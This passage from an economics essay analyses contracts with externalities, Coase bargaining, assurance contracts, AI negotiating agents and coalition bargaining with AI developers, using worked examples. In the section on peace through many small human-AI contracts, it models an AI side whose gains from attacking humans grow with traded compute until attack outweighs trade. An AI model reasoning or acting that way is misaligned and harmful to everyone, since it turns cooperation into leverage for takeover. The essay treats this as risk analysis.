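Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, shows how pessimistic a principal must be before divide and conquer is its best strategy in games with a "potential", a single function Φ such that, whenever one person changes her choice, her payoff changes by her personal weight times the change in Φ. In Halac's example both weights are 1, and Φ is 0 if nobody joins, −2 if one person does and −3 if both do. Payments add to the potential. A common prediction is that people play the equilibrium with the highest potential, which here means that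 both join once the payments total 3 and each gets at least 1. Offers of 2 and 1 meet this condition at the lowest possible cost, as do offers of 1.5 each. Chan proves that, under some conditions on how people's choices interact, divide and conquer is optimal for a principal who makes this prediction and for any more pessimistic one, while a more optimistic principal might save money with other offers.

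Chan also works out the order. The principal starts with the people who have the lowest weights. For a shared good or harm, these are the people who care least about it, or who need money most. An interest group that buys votes would start with voters who are poor or have little interest in the result. By the same logic, a developer buying consent to a shared risk would start with people who are poor or unworried. (A sharp consent threshold like that of the three communities violates one of Chan's conditions, because B's signature can make signing either more or less costly for A, depending on C.)

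If the principal can pay only when the project succeeds, an investor's size also affects her terms. Halac describes a project in which each unit invested adds one third to the chance of success, while a safe investment returns 10 per cent. One investor has two units and another has one. If the principal wins over the large investor first, it must promise her 15 per cent and the small one 10 per cent, for a total cost of 0.4 units. In the opposite order, it must promise the small investor 30 per cent and the large one 10 per cent, for a total of 0.5. The principal therefore approaches the large investor first and gives her the better terms.

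Unequal offers are not always necessary. In *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, Yuan (2026) designs a team bonus scheme in which members first choose between two public messages, "collaborate" and "monopolize". The scheme makes full effort the only outcome, at the lowest cost and without discriminating between members.

### Exclusive contracts

Suppose an AI supplier has three customers, A, B and C, and faces a possible rival with lower costs. The rival will enter the market only if at least two customers are free to buy from it. Its entry would save each free customer 10. If the rival stays out, the supplier earns 8 from each customer, or 24 in total. The supplier offers contracts that forbid customers to buy from anyone else.

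Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley analysed such contracts in 1991, and Segal includes their model as a special case. The numbers are the same as in the example of the three communities. If each customer expects the others to sign, all sign for almost nothing. Otherwise, the supplier can pay A and B 10 each and keep 4. Unlike in the earlier example, a customer who signs alone loses 10, because the rival enters and that customer cannot use the rival. Customers are therefore more willing to sign when others do, which is the condition under which Segal's two bans reduce the number of deals.

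The supplier can do better by approaching customers one at a time. If A refuses, the supplier can still pay B and C 10 each and make a profit, so A would lose the benefit of competition anyway. A therefore signs for almost nothing. If B then refuses, the supplier can pay C 10, so B also signs for almost nothing. The rival stays out, although no customer has misjudged what the others will do. Segal reports that Segal and Whinston likewise found that exclusion at no cost may be the only outcome when customers decide in sequence, while the simultaneous version also has an equilibrium in which all of them refuse.

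The three communities are also more vulnerable when the developer deals with them one at a time. Even a project that earns only 15 can go ahead. Community A can block it, since buying both B and C would cost 20, so the developer pays A 10. Once A has signed, B cannot block the project, because the developer would still gain by paying C 10 instead. B therefore signs for almost nothing, and the developer keeps about 5, even though the project does 30 of harm.

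### Exploitation without coordination failure

In Genicot and Ray's *Contracts and Externalities* (2003), an agent without a contract is better off when more of the other agents also have none. The principal can still leave the agents worse off than if none of them had signed, even though the model explicitly rules out coordination failure among the agents.

For example, Ines, Jonas and Kemi are translators who sell their work independently, in a market that needs enough translators to attract clients. A translator who stays independent earns 9 if both of the others do too, 5 if only one of them does, and 2 if neither does. An exclusive contract with any of the three is worth 6 to a developer, which can make each translator one offer. Payoffs depend only on who has signed by the end, so the result can be found by working backwards from the last offer.

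1. If only Kemi is left and the other two have signed, she would earn 2 on her own. She accepts an offer of 2.
2. If Ines has signed and the developer now approaches Jonas, he must consider what happens if he refuses. The developer would offer Kemi 5, which is what she could earn alongside Jonas. That is still profitable, so Kemi would sign and Jonas would end up alone with 2. He therefore accepts 2, and then so does Kemi.
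3. If nobody has signed and Ines refuses, the developer would have to pay Jonas 9 and Kemi 5. Two contracts worth 12 would cost it 14, so it would give up. All three translators would keep 9.
4. The developer therefore has to pay Ines 9, at a loss of 3. But her signature makes the other two cheap. It pays 13 for three contracts worth 18, while the translators get 13 in total instead of 27.

Jonas and Kemi would pay Ines to refuse, but they have no arrangement for doing so. Ines gains nothing by refusing, since she gets 9 either way.

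With larger groups, Genicot and Ray find that the principal works in two phases. It first makes simultaneous offers to some people, on good though varying terms, then approaches the rest one at a time with offers close to the lowest outside option. If it can return to people who have refused, there are many equilibria. In some of them the group can hold out for a time, but it must eventually give in. As people become more patient, the longest possible delay grows without limit, but their average discounted payoff stays clearly below what permanent freedom would give them.

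Genicot (2001), in *Bonded Labor and Serfdom*, applies a related idea to labourers who choose bondage because they have no better alternative. Bonded labour may itself keep better alternatives from developing, in which case a ban can help them develop. An AI market could work similarly if human teachers, doctors or translators need many clients to stay in business, since each person who switches to AI leaves them with fewer.

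### What changes in a large population

With three communities, one refusal can still affect the outcome. Segal also studies what happens as the number of agents grows, using company takeovers as the main example. Suppose a buyer would raise a company's share value by running it better. If each small shareholder thinks their own decision makes no difference, they will sell only at the higher future value. The buyer then makes no profit on the shares to cover its costs, so a beneficial takeover fails.

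The buyer could try to make every shareholder pivotal with a bid that is valid only if all of them sell. Segal shows that small imperfections make this fail. If each of 10,000 people has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing to reply, the chance that all of them reply is about 0.005 per cent. In general, people stop being pivotal if the expected number of missing replies grows without limit as the population grows, even if each person's chance of not replying shrinks towards zero. The same happens without missing replies if both payoffs and offers change gradually with the total number of deals.

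For a harmful project, this works in the developer's favour. Suppose the project needs consent from 5,000 of 10,000 people and would cost each of the 10,000 people 10, and that 1 per cent of signatures get lost at random. However many other people sign, the chance that one person's signature decides the outcome is at most about 5.6 per cent, so signing costs her at most about 0.56 on average. An offer of 0.60 is therefore worth accepting, whatever she expects others to do. The developer can make this offer to 5,100 people, which allows for lost signatures, and pay about 3,000 for consent to a project that does 100,000 of harm. If no signatures got lost, the developer would have to pay 50,000 to get consent from people who avoided the bad equilibrium.

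Equal treatment no longer offers much protection. Offering all 10,000 people 0.60 each would cost 6,000, still only 6 per cent of the harm.

### The price of personal data

Data markets have a similar structure. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu et al., 2022) models a platform that buys data from people whose characteristics are correlated. When one person sells her data, she also reveals something about others. The others then have less privacy left to protect and will accept a lower price, so the price of data falls below its social cost.

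Suppose a platform wants to predict the same characteristic for Mia and Noor, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Mia's data fully reveals her own characteristic and explains 0.9², or 81 per cent, of the variation in Noor's. Full disclosure would cost each woman 10 and is worth 7 per person to the platform, with partial disclosure in proportion. If the characteristics were unrelated, neither woman would sell. But if Noor expects Mia to sell, she expects to lose 8.1 whether or not she sells her own data, and selling costs her only another 1.9. The same is true for Mia if she expects Noor to sell. Both sell for 1.9, so the platform pays 3.8 for data whose disclosure costs the women 20.

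If each expects the other to refuse, the platform can still pay Mia 10. It learns everything about her and 81 per cent of what it wants to know about Noor, and this information is worth 12.67 to the platform in total. Noor loses 8.1 and gets nothing, like the third community.

Acemoglu and co-authors find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. They identify conditions under which shutting down the data market would raise welfare, and propose that a mediator handle the data instead. But low prices do not prove that a market is harmful. If the data were worth more to the platform than privacy is to its users, selling would be efficient, and the low price would affect only who gets the gains.

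### Peace through billions of small contracts

Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on many small trades to give humans and AI systems a reason to keep the peace. Their calculation includes gains to the two sides but not each contract's effects on other people. The contracting models suggest how these effects could change the result, but only by inference, since none of the models was built for contracts between humans and AI systems.

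If a contract affects only the people who sign it, the models support the proposal. Segal's public offers are efficient when people who refuse are unaffected by others' deals. Bloch and Gomes, in *Contracting with externalities and outside options*, reach a similar result for groups that form over time, as long as the members do not fail to coordinate. If a contract benefits outsiders, as a trade that produces a new vaccine might, the likely problem is too few contracts.

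Contracts that harm outsiders are more worrying. An AI system might ask for computing power in return, which could make it more dangerous to everyone. Suppose each of eight billion people is offered a contract that gives her and the AI side 3 units each but does 8 units of harm, divided equally among all people. Her share of the harm from her own contract is only a billionth of a unit, so she signs. If everyone signs, each person gains 3 and loses 8, but someone who refused would still lose 8 and gain nothing.

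Such contracts could also weaken the peace. In Salib and Goldstein's game, 1,667 rounds of trade are enough to outweigh a successful attack. Suppose that each round earns the AI side 3 and also adds 2 to the 5,000 it could gain by attacking. After 5,000 rounds, an attack would bring 15,000, and the AI side would have to expect more than 5,000 further rounds for trade to be worth more. If it discounts future earnings, the gains from attacking would eventually exceed the value of all further trade. No individual customer has much reason to take this into account when agreeing a price.

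Another concern, based on Genicot and Ray's model, is that good early terms may not last. People who sign while human alternatives still exist can get a fair price, but their contracts may weaken those alternatives for people who sign later.

Outsiders may also react to a contract. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) models a principal who contracts with one agent while a third party, whom the principal cannot contract with, chooses its own action. Because the principal designs the contract to maximise its own payoff, it has a reason to consider the outsider's losses only if they lead the outsider to do something that affects the principal.

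*Contractual Chains* (Watson 2024) is more hopeful. It shows that contracts between pairs can come very close to an efficient outcome even if people cannot contract directly with everyone who affects them, as long as a chain of possible contracts connects them all and they follow a suitable procedure. In Watson's procedure, people make or cancel contracts in sequence, using cancellation penalties and assurance contracts, which typically bind a person only if others commit too. But Watson assumes that everyone can verify the outcome and that an outside authority enforces the payments. For contracts with AI systems, meeting these assumptions would require someone who can measure how much each one adds to a shared risk, and courts that could still collect damages if the peace failed.

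## Whether a large population can bargain by voluntary agreement

The public could also make the first offer, by pooling money to buy more safety than a developer would otherwise provide. Suppose an extra month of tests before a model's release is worth $10 to each person affected, and the developer will run the tests if the group pays it $5 per person. Everyone would gain from this deal, but a large group may be unable to arrange it unless someone can force people to pay.

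### The Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient result whoever holds the legal rights. Suppose releasing a model early earns a developer 6 and harms one neighbour by 10. If the neighbour has the right to block the release, the developer cannot offer her enough to change her mind. If the developer has the right to go ahead, she can pay it 8 to wait. The developer waits in both cases, and the law affects only whether the neighbour has to pay.

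Economists call this the Coase theorem, but Medema (2020) notes that some accept versions others consider demonstrably false. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give a modern version with three conditions: property rights are clear and perfectly enforced, the parties have complete information, and negotiation is free. They add that nobody has proved the theorem in full generality. Coase's own examples had only two parties, one harming the other, so free riding never came up.

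With two parties, someone who refuses to negotiate gets no deal. In a larger group, the others can make a deal without her, and she may benefit from it anyway. The usual versions of the theorem leave this out because they assume that everyone takes part in the negotiation.

### Choosing whether to take part

In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) argue that voluntary bargaining has two stages. People first decide independently whether to take part, and those who do then bargain efficiently among themselves.

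Suppose that nine people want the safety tests, which would cost $45 in total. Five participants would buy them, because the tests are worth $50 to the five together. Four would not. Each person's decision then depends on how many of the others take part:

- If fewer than four do, the group will not buy the tests whatever she decides.
- If exactly four do, she is pivotal. By joining she gets the tests for $9, a gain of $1.
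- If five or more do, she gets the tests anyway, and joining would cost her between $5 and $7.50.

So each person would rather stay out unless she is pivotal, and even then she gains little by joining.

This game has several equilibria. In one, nobody takes part, because a single participant would achieve nothing. In others, exactly five people take part and gain $1 each, while the other four gain $10 each. Nothing determines which five take part, and if people have no way to sort themselves into these roles, a natural prediction is that everyone joins with the same probability, the one that makes joining and staying out equally good.

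With three people and a cost of $15, two participants are enough. A person gains $2.50 by joining if exactly one of the others joins, and loses $5 by joining if both do. If each joins with probability p, the expected gain equals the expected loss when 2p(1 − p) × 2.50 = p² × 5, so p is one half. The same calculation for larger groups, still at $5 per person, gives these results.

| People | Participants needed | Chance that each person joins | Chance that the group buys the tests |
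|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 27% | 13% |
| 7 | 4 | 18% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 5 | 13% | 0.35% |

Dixit and Olson likewise find outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and show that the efficient equilibrium does not survive even very small transaction costs. It is easy to see how this could happen in a large group. With a million and one people, 500,001 participants could buy the tests, but each would gain only a thousandth of a cent. Reading the contract would cost them more than that. (In the laboratory, Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, found a milder failure than the theory predicts.)

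People could instead decide one at a time, in public. With nine people, the first four can refuse, knowing that each of the last five will be pivotal and will join. The group gets its tests, but refusing early is worth $10 and joining late is worth $1. In *Not It*, McEvoy finds that people in this position race to opt out first.

Defenders of the Coase theorem can object that its condition about property rights isn't met when nobody can withhold a good from non-payers. Ellingsen and Paltseva therefore study goods whose owners can exclude others. In their example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The families do best by buying the good cable together, for a gain of 8 each.

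But suppose one family refuses to contribute, expecting to negotiate for access once the cable is there. The other family can then sell access for half its value. It would end up with 4 from buying the good cable and 5 from buying the poor one, so it buys the poor one. The family that refused gets 10, more than the 8 it would have got by cooperating.

The model for larger groups works similarly. Suppose there are ten people, the fixed cost of production is 0.1, and anyone who stays out can later buy access on terms that leave her two-thirds of its value. By the model's formula, only six people join at the start, and the quality of the good is 14.7 when 20 would be best for the group.

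This result depends on what refusing to take part means. Ellingsen and Paltseva follow Dixit and Olson in assuming that someone who stays out can ignore all offers but cannot make one first, and they consider the second assumption debatable. In their later model, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, two players reach an efficient outcome whether or not participation is voluntary. With more than two players and voluntary participation, every equilibrium they consider is inefficient in some situations.

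### When only you know what a deal is worth to you

Dixit and Olson's result does not depend on private information. A second problem arises when people have private valuations, because they can misreport them. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a group that must decide yes or no and needs everyone's agreement. Each person may gain or lose from a yes, and only she knows how much. Mailath and Postlewaite prove that, under very mild conditions and if people's valuations are statistically independent, the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes tends to zero as the group grows.

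For example, suppose the tests cost $4 per person, and each person is equally likely to value them at $10 or at $2. Two people can solve this problem. If both say $10, they pay $4 each. If one says $10 and the other $2, they pay $6 and $2. If both say $2, they do without the tests. Someone who values the tests at $10 and says so gains $6 or $4, depending on the other's answer, or $5 on average. If she says $2 instead, she gains $8 or nothing, or $4 on average. She does better to be honest, because if she lies, she might not get the tests.

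With 100 people and prices still at $6 and $2, someone who values the tests at $10 gains $4 by answering honestly when her answer is decisive, but loses $4 when the tests would have gone ahead anyway. Her answer is decisive at most about 8 per cent of the time, so honesty leaves her better off on average only if the tests would rarely go ahead without her honest answer.

Other prices don't help much. The last column below gives the best any scheme can do if nobody expects to lose by taking part and payments cover the cost on average.

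| People | Chance that the tests are worth their cost | Highest possible chance that the group buys worthwhile tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1.6% |

In a large group, people who value the tests highly can pretend not to, so a voluntary scheme cannot raise much more per person than the least interested person would pay. If that amount covers the cost per person, a flat charge works and nobody needs to reveal how much they value the tests. In the example it is $2, which is too little. Mailath and Postlewaite also give a case where everyone knows that a yes is efficient, but the probability of a yes still tends to zero as the group grows.

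Safety measures that slow down AI development are a hard case because some people value them negatively. A patient who hopes that AI research will produce a cure would want compensation for a delay, and if the group offered it, healthy people would have a reason to claim it too. The assumption that people's valuations are independent also fits less well here, since opinions about AI risk partly rest on shared evidence. In principle, an organiser could use this overlap to check each person's answer against the others'.

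Large groups can also succeed when information is private. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study groups that succeed if a required fraction of their members make a personal sacrifice to take part. Under the best possible organisation, the chance of success in very large groups tends to either one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction falls as the group grows. A boycott that needs a third of all customers still needs a third when there are a billion. A lawsuit is much more promising because it may need only a few hundred plaintiffs, however many people the developer has harmed.

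### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract commits each signer to pay only if enough others sign too. This removes the fear of paying for a project that then fails, which is an obstacle to ordinary fundraising. But participants in Dixit and Olson's game already have this protection, since they pay only once they have agreed to buy. The problem in their game is that people would rather let others participate than do so themselves.

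An assurance contract can solve that problem only by making everyone pivotal. If a contract asks each of the nine people for $5 and is void unless all nine sign, each gains $5 by signing and nobody can free ride. But this works only if the signatories would stick to that condition. If only eight signed, they would still gain by buying the tests for about $5.63 each, and someone who expects them to do so will hold out. And with thousands of people, a few are bound to miss the message, as in Segal's takeover example, which would void the contract.

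In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a variant, the dominant assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur profits if the contract succeeds but pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people do. Suppose the nine people would pay $6 each if all of them sign, and those who sign get $1 if anyone refuses. Someone who signs gains $4 if all the others sign and $1 if they don't, while someone who refuses gets nothing. Each person then does best by signing, whatever she expects the others to do, so the equilibrium in which nobody signs disappears. If five signatures were enough, though, someone who expected five others to sign would still prefer to stay out.

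Neither contract deals with private valuations. If one of the nine values the tests at only $2, she will not sign for $5 or $6, and the contract fails. The organiser could offer her a lower price but cannot tell her apart from someone who is pretending to value the tests less.

### Compulsory participation

Dixit and Olson end by outlining a form of coercion that restores efficiency. Compulsion removes free riding, and it can also work when only each person knows how much they value the tests. Suppose that 100 people vote on the tests and that, if the tests go ahead, everyone must pay $4 however they voted. People who value the tests at $10 would gain $6 and vote yes, while those who value them at $2 would lose $2 and vote no, so nobody has a reason to lie. The gains cover the losses if at least a quarter of the group votes yes, so a threshold of one quarter always gives the efficient decision.

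The drawback is that up to three-quarters of the group may have to pay for something that is not worth the price to them. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) shows that little coercion may be needed, and that under some property rights structures a group can solve its public-good problem voluntarily. This complicates Coase's claim, because when information is private, the initial rights can affect whether a deal happens as well as who pays.

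Compulsion also requires an authority. A national government can tax its residents to pay for safety tests or order a developer to run them. No institution can do the same for the whole world, so governments would need a treaty, which could fail in the same way as Vohra and Ray's pollution treaty.

### AI agents that negotiate for individuals

A newer proposal relies on AI to make mass bargaining practical. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines everyone having an AI agent that can negotiate for them, based on their preferences, with millions of other agents at once. In one example from *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a delivery truck's agent pays a fee for the truck to pass the home of a child with asthma, or reroutes it if that is cheaper. In another, 10,000 residents' agents form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price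 for accepting a factory's pollution. Obadia (2026) describes a similar future in a research programme of the British funding agency ARIA, with agents that also verify whether the other side has kept its promises.

Such agents could remove one obstacle to agreement, the cost of preparing to negotiate. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) analyses negotiations in which the parties must pay some costs before talks can start. Suppose a deal is worth $10, the parties would split it equally, and preparing for talks costs one of them $6 and the other $1. The deal is worth more than the total cost of $7, but the first party would spend $6 to get $5, so the talks never begin. The parties could negotiate over who pays for the preparation, but those talks would have costs of their own. If an AI agent cuts the $6 to a few cents, both parties gain from preparing and the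 talks can go ahead.

Free riding is a separate problem that remains even when negotiating is effortless, as it already was in the nine-person game. An agent that serves only its user would conclude that her participation is unlikely to decide the outcome and advise her to stay out. Agents might commit themselves through code that others can inspect, as in DiGiovanni's model, and contribute only if everyone else's agent runs the same code. But each person must first choose whether to use such an agent, which leaves her with the same decision about whether to take part.

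Private information is also a problem for the voluntary "bargaining club" that Krier proposes as a solution to holdouts. Suppose a developer needs the consent of 100 homeowners to build a data centre. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns these numbers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that homeowners would not benefit from exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price and too high a number could prevent the deal.

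However, suppose half the owners would accept $2,000 and the other half $10,000, while the developer would pay up to $8,000 per home. The deal is efficient, since the harm averages $6,000 per home. But a single price that everyone accepts has to be at least $10,000, so the developer refuses. If the club instead paid each owner the amount she entered, the developer could afford the total if everyone were honest, but owners who would accept $2,000 would enter $10,000. The club could also accept $7,000 for everyone and overrule those who want more, but then the agreement would no longer be voluntary. Krier suggests taxing people on the prices they claim and making coalitions that block a project compensate those who lose out as a result. These measures might well work, but they rely on compulsion, not on easy communication.

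An agent could solve the problem of private information if it knew its user's true valuation and refused to misreport it. But users would have little reason to choose such an agent. Krier wants people to have complete privacy and control over what their agents know about them, and expects competition to make agents loyal. A loyal agent would keep its user's valuation secret whenever that got her a better price. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information for this reason. They also argue that markets full of agents can remain inefficient because of externalities, private information and agents that do not fully share their users' aims. For example, agents that make applying for jobs almost effortless can overwhelm employers with applications.

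Shahidi and colleagues do think agents could improve collective arrangements. Some procedures that work well in theory require people to rank thousands of options. Nobody has time to do that, but an agent could do it for them. If a public already has an authority that can collect payments, agents could give that authority much better information about what people want. The authority would need to verify identities, since one person could otherwise register many agents and collect compensation for each.

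It also matters who runs the agents. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from agents that a platform provides, which may steer users towards choices that serve the platform. People bargaining with an AI developer might use an agent that runs on that developer's own model.

In Krier's view, the state has to enforce the agents' contracts. Krier would also have it prohibit actions that could cause a catastrophe, such as releasing a pathogen, rather than leave them to bargaining, because no price could make them acceptable.

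## When forming a coalition raises or lowers a group's share

Even if a group overcomes these obstacles and its members agree to bargain as one, they may end up with less than if they had stayed separate.

Suppose a developer and two people can create a surplus of 1 if all three agree, and get nothing otherwise. Under the Nash bargaining solution, each gets a third. If the two people merge into one player, that player and the developer each get half, which leaves each person with a quarter. With 99 people the loss is larger, because merging cuts their combined share from 99 per cent of the surplus to 50 per cent.

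Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, and it goes back to work John Harsanyi published in 1977. A modeller who treats a population as one player assumes this merger, which may lower the population's share in the model.

### Rights to talk

The paradox could be an artefact of treating two people as if they were one. Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, therefore build a group's preferences out of those of its members. Their solution, which they published in its final form in 2004, maximises the product of

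(xᵢ − dᵢ)^(1/cᵢ)

over all players, as Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) write it in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*. Here cᵢ is the number of people in player i's group. For the pair and the developer, the product is √x₁ · √x₂ · x₃, which is largest when the two people get a quarter each and the developer gets a half. The exponents within a group always add up to 1, so a group counts as much as a single person, however many members it has.

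One condition behind this solution is that members of a group of identical people do as well as if one of them bargained for them all. In a group of two, for every cent the representative wins for herself, the developer must pay her partner a cent too. Her gains cost the developer twice as much as they would if she bargained only for herself, so she gets less.

Hart's *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* describes pure bargaining as a choice between unanimous agreement and complete disagreement. Chae and Heidhues find that merging is unprofitable in this setting. They explain, according to Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga's *Bargaining and membership*, that a merger reduces several "rights to talk" to one, which benefits outsiders.

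Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines the "right to talk" as the right to make a proposal. In each round, every group settles on a proposal, and one of these is chosen at random. If another group rejects it, the proposing group may drop out permanently, which in pure bargaining leaves everyone with nothing.

Suppose this risk is 10 per cent. If the pair and the developer are equally likely to propose, each expects a half. The responder will accept 0.45, which is 90 per cent of what it could expect from another round, and the proposer keeps 0.55. If the pair instead proposes two-thirds of the time, as often as its two members combined would if they bargained separately, it keeps 0.70 when it proposes and gets 0.60 when the developer does, or two-thirds on average. Merging then doesn't reduce the pair's share, because in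 this game a group's share equals its chance of making the proposal. In a later version with the same title, Vidal-Puga (2012) proves that keeping members' proposal rights removes the paradox in all convex games, where a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it.

*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) finds that a consistency condition and a few other general properties leave open whether a group's power should grow with its size. These properties allow a family of solutions in which a group of c people has bargaining power proportional to c^α, for some constant α ≥ 0. A merged group of c people that faces a single developer then gets a share of c^α/(c^α + 1).

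| α | Share of 2 merged people | Share of 99 merged people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 91% |
| 1 | 67% | 99% |
| 2 | 80% | 99.99% |

If they bargained separately, the two people would get a combined 67 per cent and the 99 people a combined 99 per cent. Merging therefore lowers a group's share if α is below 1 and raises it if α is above 1. The Chae–Heidhues solution is the case α = 0. The value of α for an organisation that spoke for a whole population is an empirical question, and it probably depends on what the organisation can do, such as propose its own terms.

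### When the developer does not need everyone

In pure bargaining every person has a veto, and people who merge give up their separate vetoes. But a developer rarely needs everyone. Suppose a project creates a surplus of 1 if the developer and at least k of n people take part, and nothing otherwise.

The Shapley value divides a surplus by paying each player its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the player who completes the required group contributes 1, and all others contribute nothing. Let the developer and the n people line up in random order. The developer completes the group if at least k people are ahead of it. It is equally likely to stand in any of the n + 1 places, and n − k + 1 of those places have at least k people ahead of them. The developer therefore gets

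(n − k + 1)/(n + 1).

In all other orders, the kth person in line completes the group, so the public gets k/(n + 1), which its members share equally. If the public merges, there are only two players. Each needs the other, so each gets half. The results for 99 people are as follows.

| Consent threshold k | Developer's share | Public's share, separately | Public's share, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
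| 1 | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% | 50% |

Merging raises the group's share if the threshold k is below (n + 1)/2, which is 50 in this example. At a low threshold, people compete to supply something the developer can get from any of them, and merging ends that competition. Each person is harder to replace when the threshold is high, so they gain more by holding out separately.

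Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found the same pattern in a different model, where one firm bargains with two groups of workers. The groups form a joint union if they are substitutes in production and separate unions if they are complements. In the Shapley calculation, if the firm can produce with either group, the two groups' combined share is a third when they bargain separately and a half when they bargain together. If the firm needs both, their combined share is two-thirds separately and a half together. People who supply training data are probably closer to substitutes, since a developer can usually replace one person's text with another's. A chip maker and an electricity company are complements, since a developer needs both.

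A partial merger can leave its members worse off than no merger. If k is 1 and 10 of the 99 people merge, the developer faces 90 possible suppliers of consent instead of 99. The public's total share rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, but the other 89 people get the benefit. The ten who merged now count as one supplier among 90, so their combined share drops by almost nine-tenths. Members of a coalition break even when 90 of the 99 people join, and gain only if more do.

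In many other settings, forming a small coalition barely changes its members' combined share. *Large Games Fair and Stable Outcomes* (Wooders and Zame, 1987) shows that in a broad class of large games, a small syndicate's Shapley value is nearly the sum of what its members would get by bargaining separately.

The effect of merging also depends on what the people could achieve without the other side. The Owen value is a version of the Shapley value for players who have formed groups. It averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive together. Vidal-Puga applies it to an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, in which two people face a third. The third can produce 2.69 alone, each of the two can produce 1 alone, and all three together can produce 5.19. If the two can produce 2.5 as a pair, merging raises each one's payoff from 1.22 to 1.25. If private information prevents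 them from gaining anything by working together, they produce only 2 as a pair, and merging lowers each one's payoff from 1.135 to 1.125. But if they merge and keep their separate rights to make proposals, each one's payoff rises to 1.167 instead.

### One large player and an ocean of small ones

With billions of people, it is easier to model the public as a continuum, in which each person is negligible and only shares of the population matter. John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley developed this approach for voting games in *Values of Large Games II*. They call the small players an "ocean" to suggest their complete lack of order or cohesion.

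Suppose the developer needs a share q of the ocean, and everyone arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. A share t of the ocean has arrived by time t, so the developer completes the group if it arrives after time q. This has probability 1 − q, so the developer gets 1 − q and the ocean gets q. The formula for n people gives the same split when n is very large. *Values of Large Games, I* proves a more general result: when a block of votes breaks up into ever smaller pieces, the value of the game to the other players approaches a limit. For example, if the developer needs two-thirds of the public, it gets 50 per cent when there are three people, 35 per cent when there are 30, and very nearly a third when there are 3,000.

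The method also works without a threshold. Let f(t) be the surplus when the developer and a share t of the public take part. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, explains that a player's value is its expected contribution to a perfectly representative sample of the players, with every sample size equally likely. The developer adds f(t) to a sample containing a share t of the public, so it gets the average of f(t) as t goes from 0 to 1.

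Let f(t) be the surplus when a fraction t of the public takes part, with f(1) = 1. If each new contributor adds less than the last, as when a model gains less and less from extra data, f(t) might be √t. The developer then gets two-thirds of the surplus and the public gets one-third. If each new contributor adds more than the last, as on a communication network, f(t) might be t². The developer then gets one-third and the public gets two-thirds. If people merged into a single bargainer, they would get half in both cases, so they should merge in the first case and stay separate in the second. This applies Horn and Wolinsky's distinction between substitutes and complements to a whole population.

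These figures depend on the assumption that the developer is equally likely to arrive at any time. Hart, in *Values of Mixed Games*, finds that games with both an ocean and large players generally have infinitely many values, which correspond to different ways of placing the large players in the ocean. If the developer always arrived last, for instance, it would get everything. *Asymptotic Value of Mixed Games* provides a good reason to prefer the uniform assumption, showing that for one class of games this assumption gives the limit of the Shapley values of large finite games. But this argument from mathematical consistency does not show that real developers have no influence over the order in which people decide.

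### Whether members would stay

A coalition that raises its members' total share may still give each of them a reason to leave. In Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga's model, each member of a group chooses whether to stay or bargain alone, and the Owen value then determines everyone's payoff. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove that if people switch one at a time, each to improve their own payoff, they always reach a point where no one can gain by switching alone.

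It comes to rest in very different places for different thresholds. Consider again a merged public of 99, whose members get 1/198 each.

- If k is 99, a person who leaves becomes one of three players whose consent the project needs, and gets a third. Others follow until the coalition has dissolved. Everyone is then better off, with 1/100 each.
- If k is 1, a person who leaves can sell the developer the one consent it needs. She and the remaining coalition are now rivals, and each gets a sixth. Others again follow, but this time everyone ends up worse off, with 1/9,900 each.
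- If k is anywhere from 2 to 98, a person who leaves alone gets nothing, because the other 98 can supply enough consents without her. She stays.

So the coalition is most valuable at k = 1, but at that threshold a member can gain by leaving alone. For thresholds from 2 to 49, forming the coalition raises the group's share and no member gains by leaving alone, though several might gain by leaving together. If k is 20, then 20 people who left together could supply the whole requirement and get a sixth between them, or 1/120 each, which is more than the 1/198 they would each get by staying. The model does not allow for such joint departures.

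It also assumes that people who leave the coalition lose their share of what it wins. But if the coalition bargains for safer AI systems, people who leave still benefit, so leaving becomes more attractive.

The developer will want to prevent a merger that costs it money. In Taschereau-Dumouchel (2010), *The Union Threat*, workers vote on whether to bargain collectively, which would lower the firm's profit, and firms without a union distort their hiring so that the vote will fail. A public that has not organised can therefore affect a company's behaviour merely because it could organise, though not always in a way that helps it. (Actual unions and class actions belong to the record of negotiations with AI developers, which comes later.)

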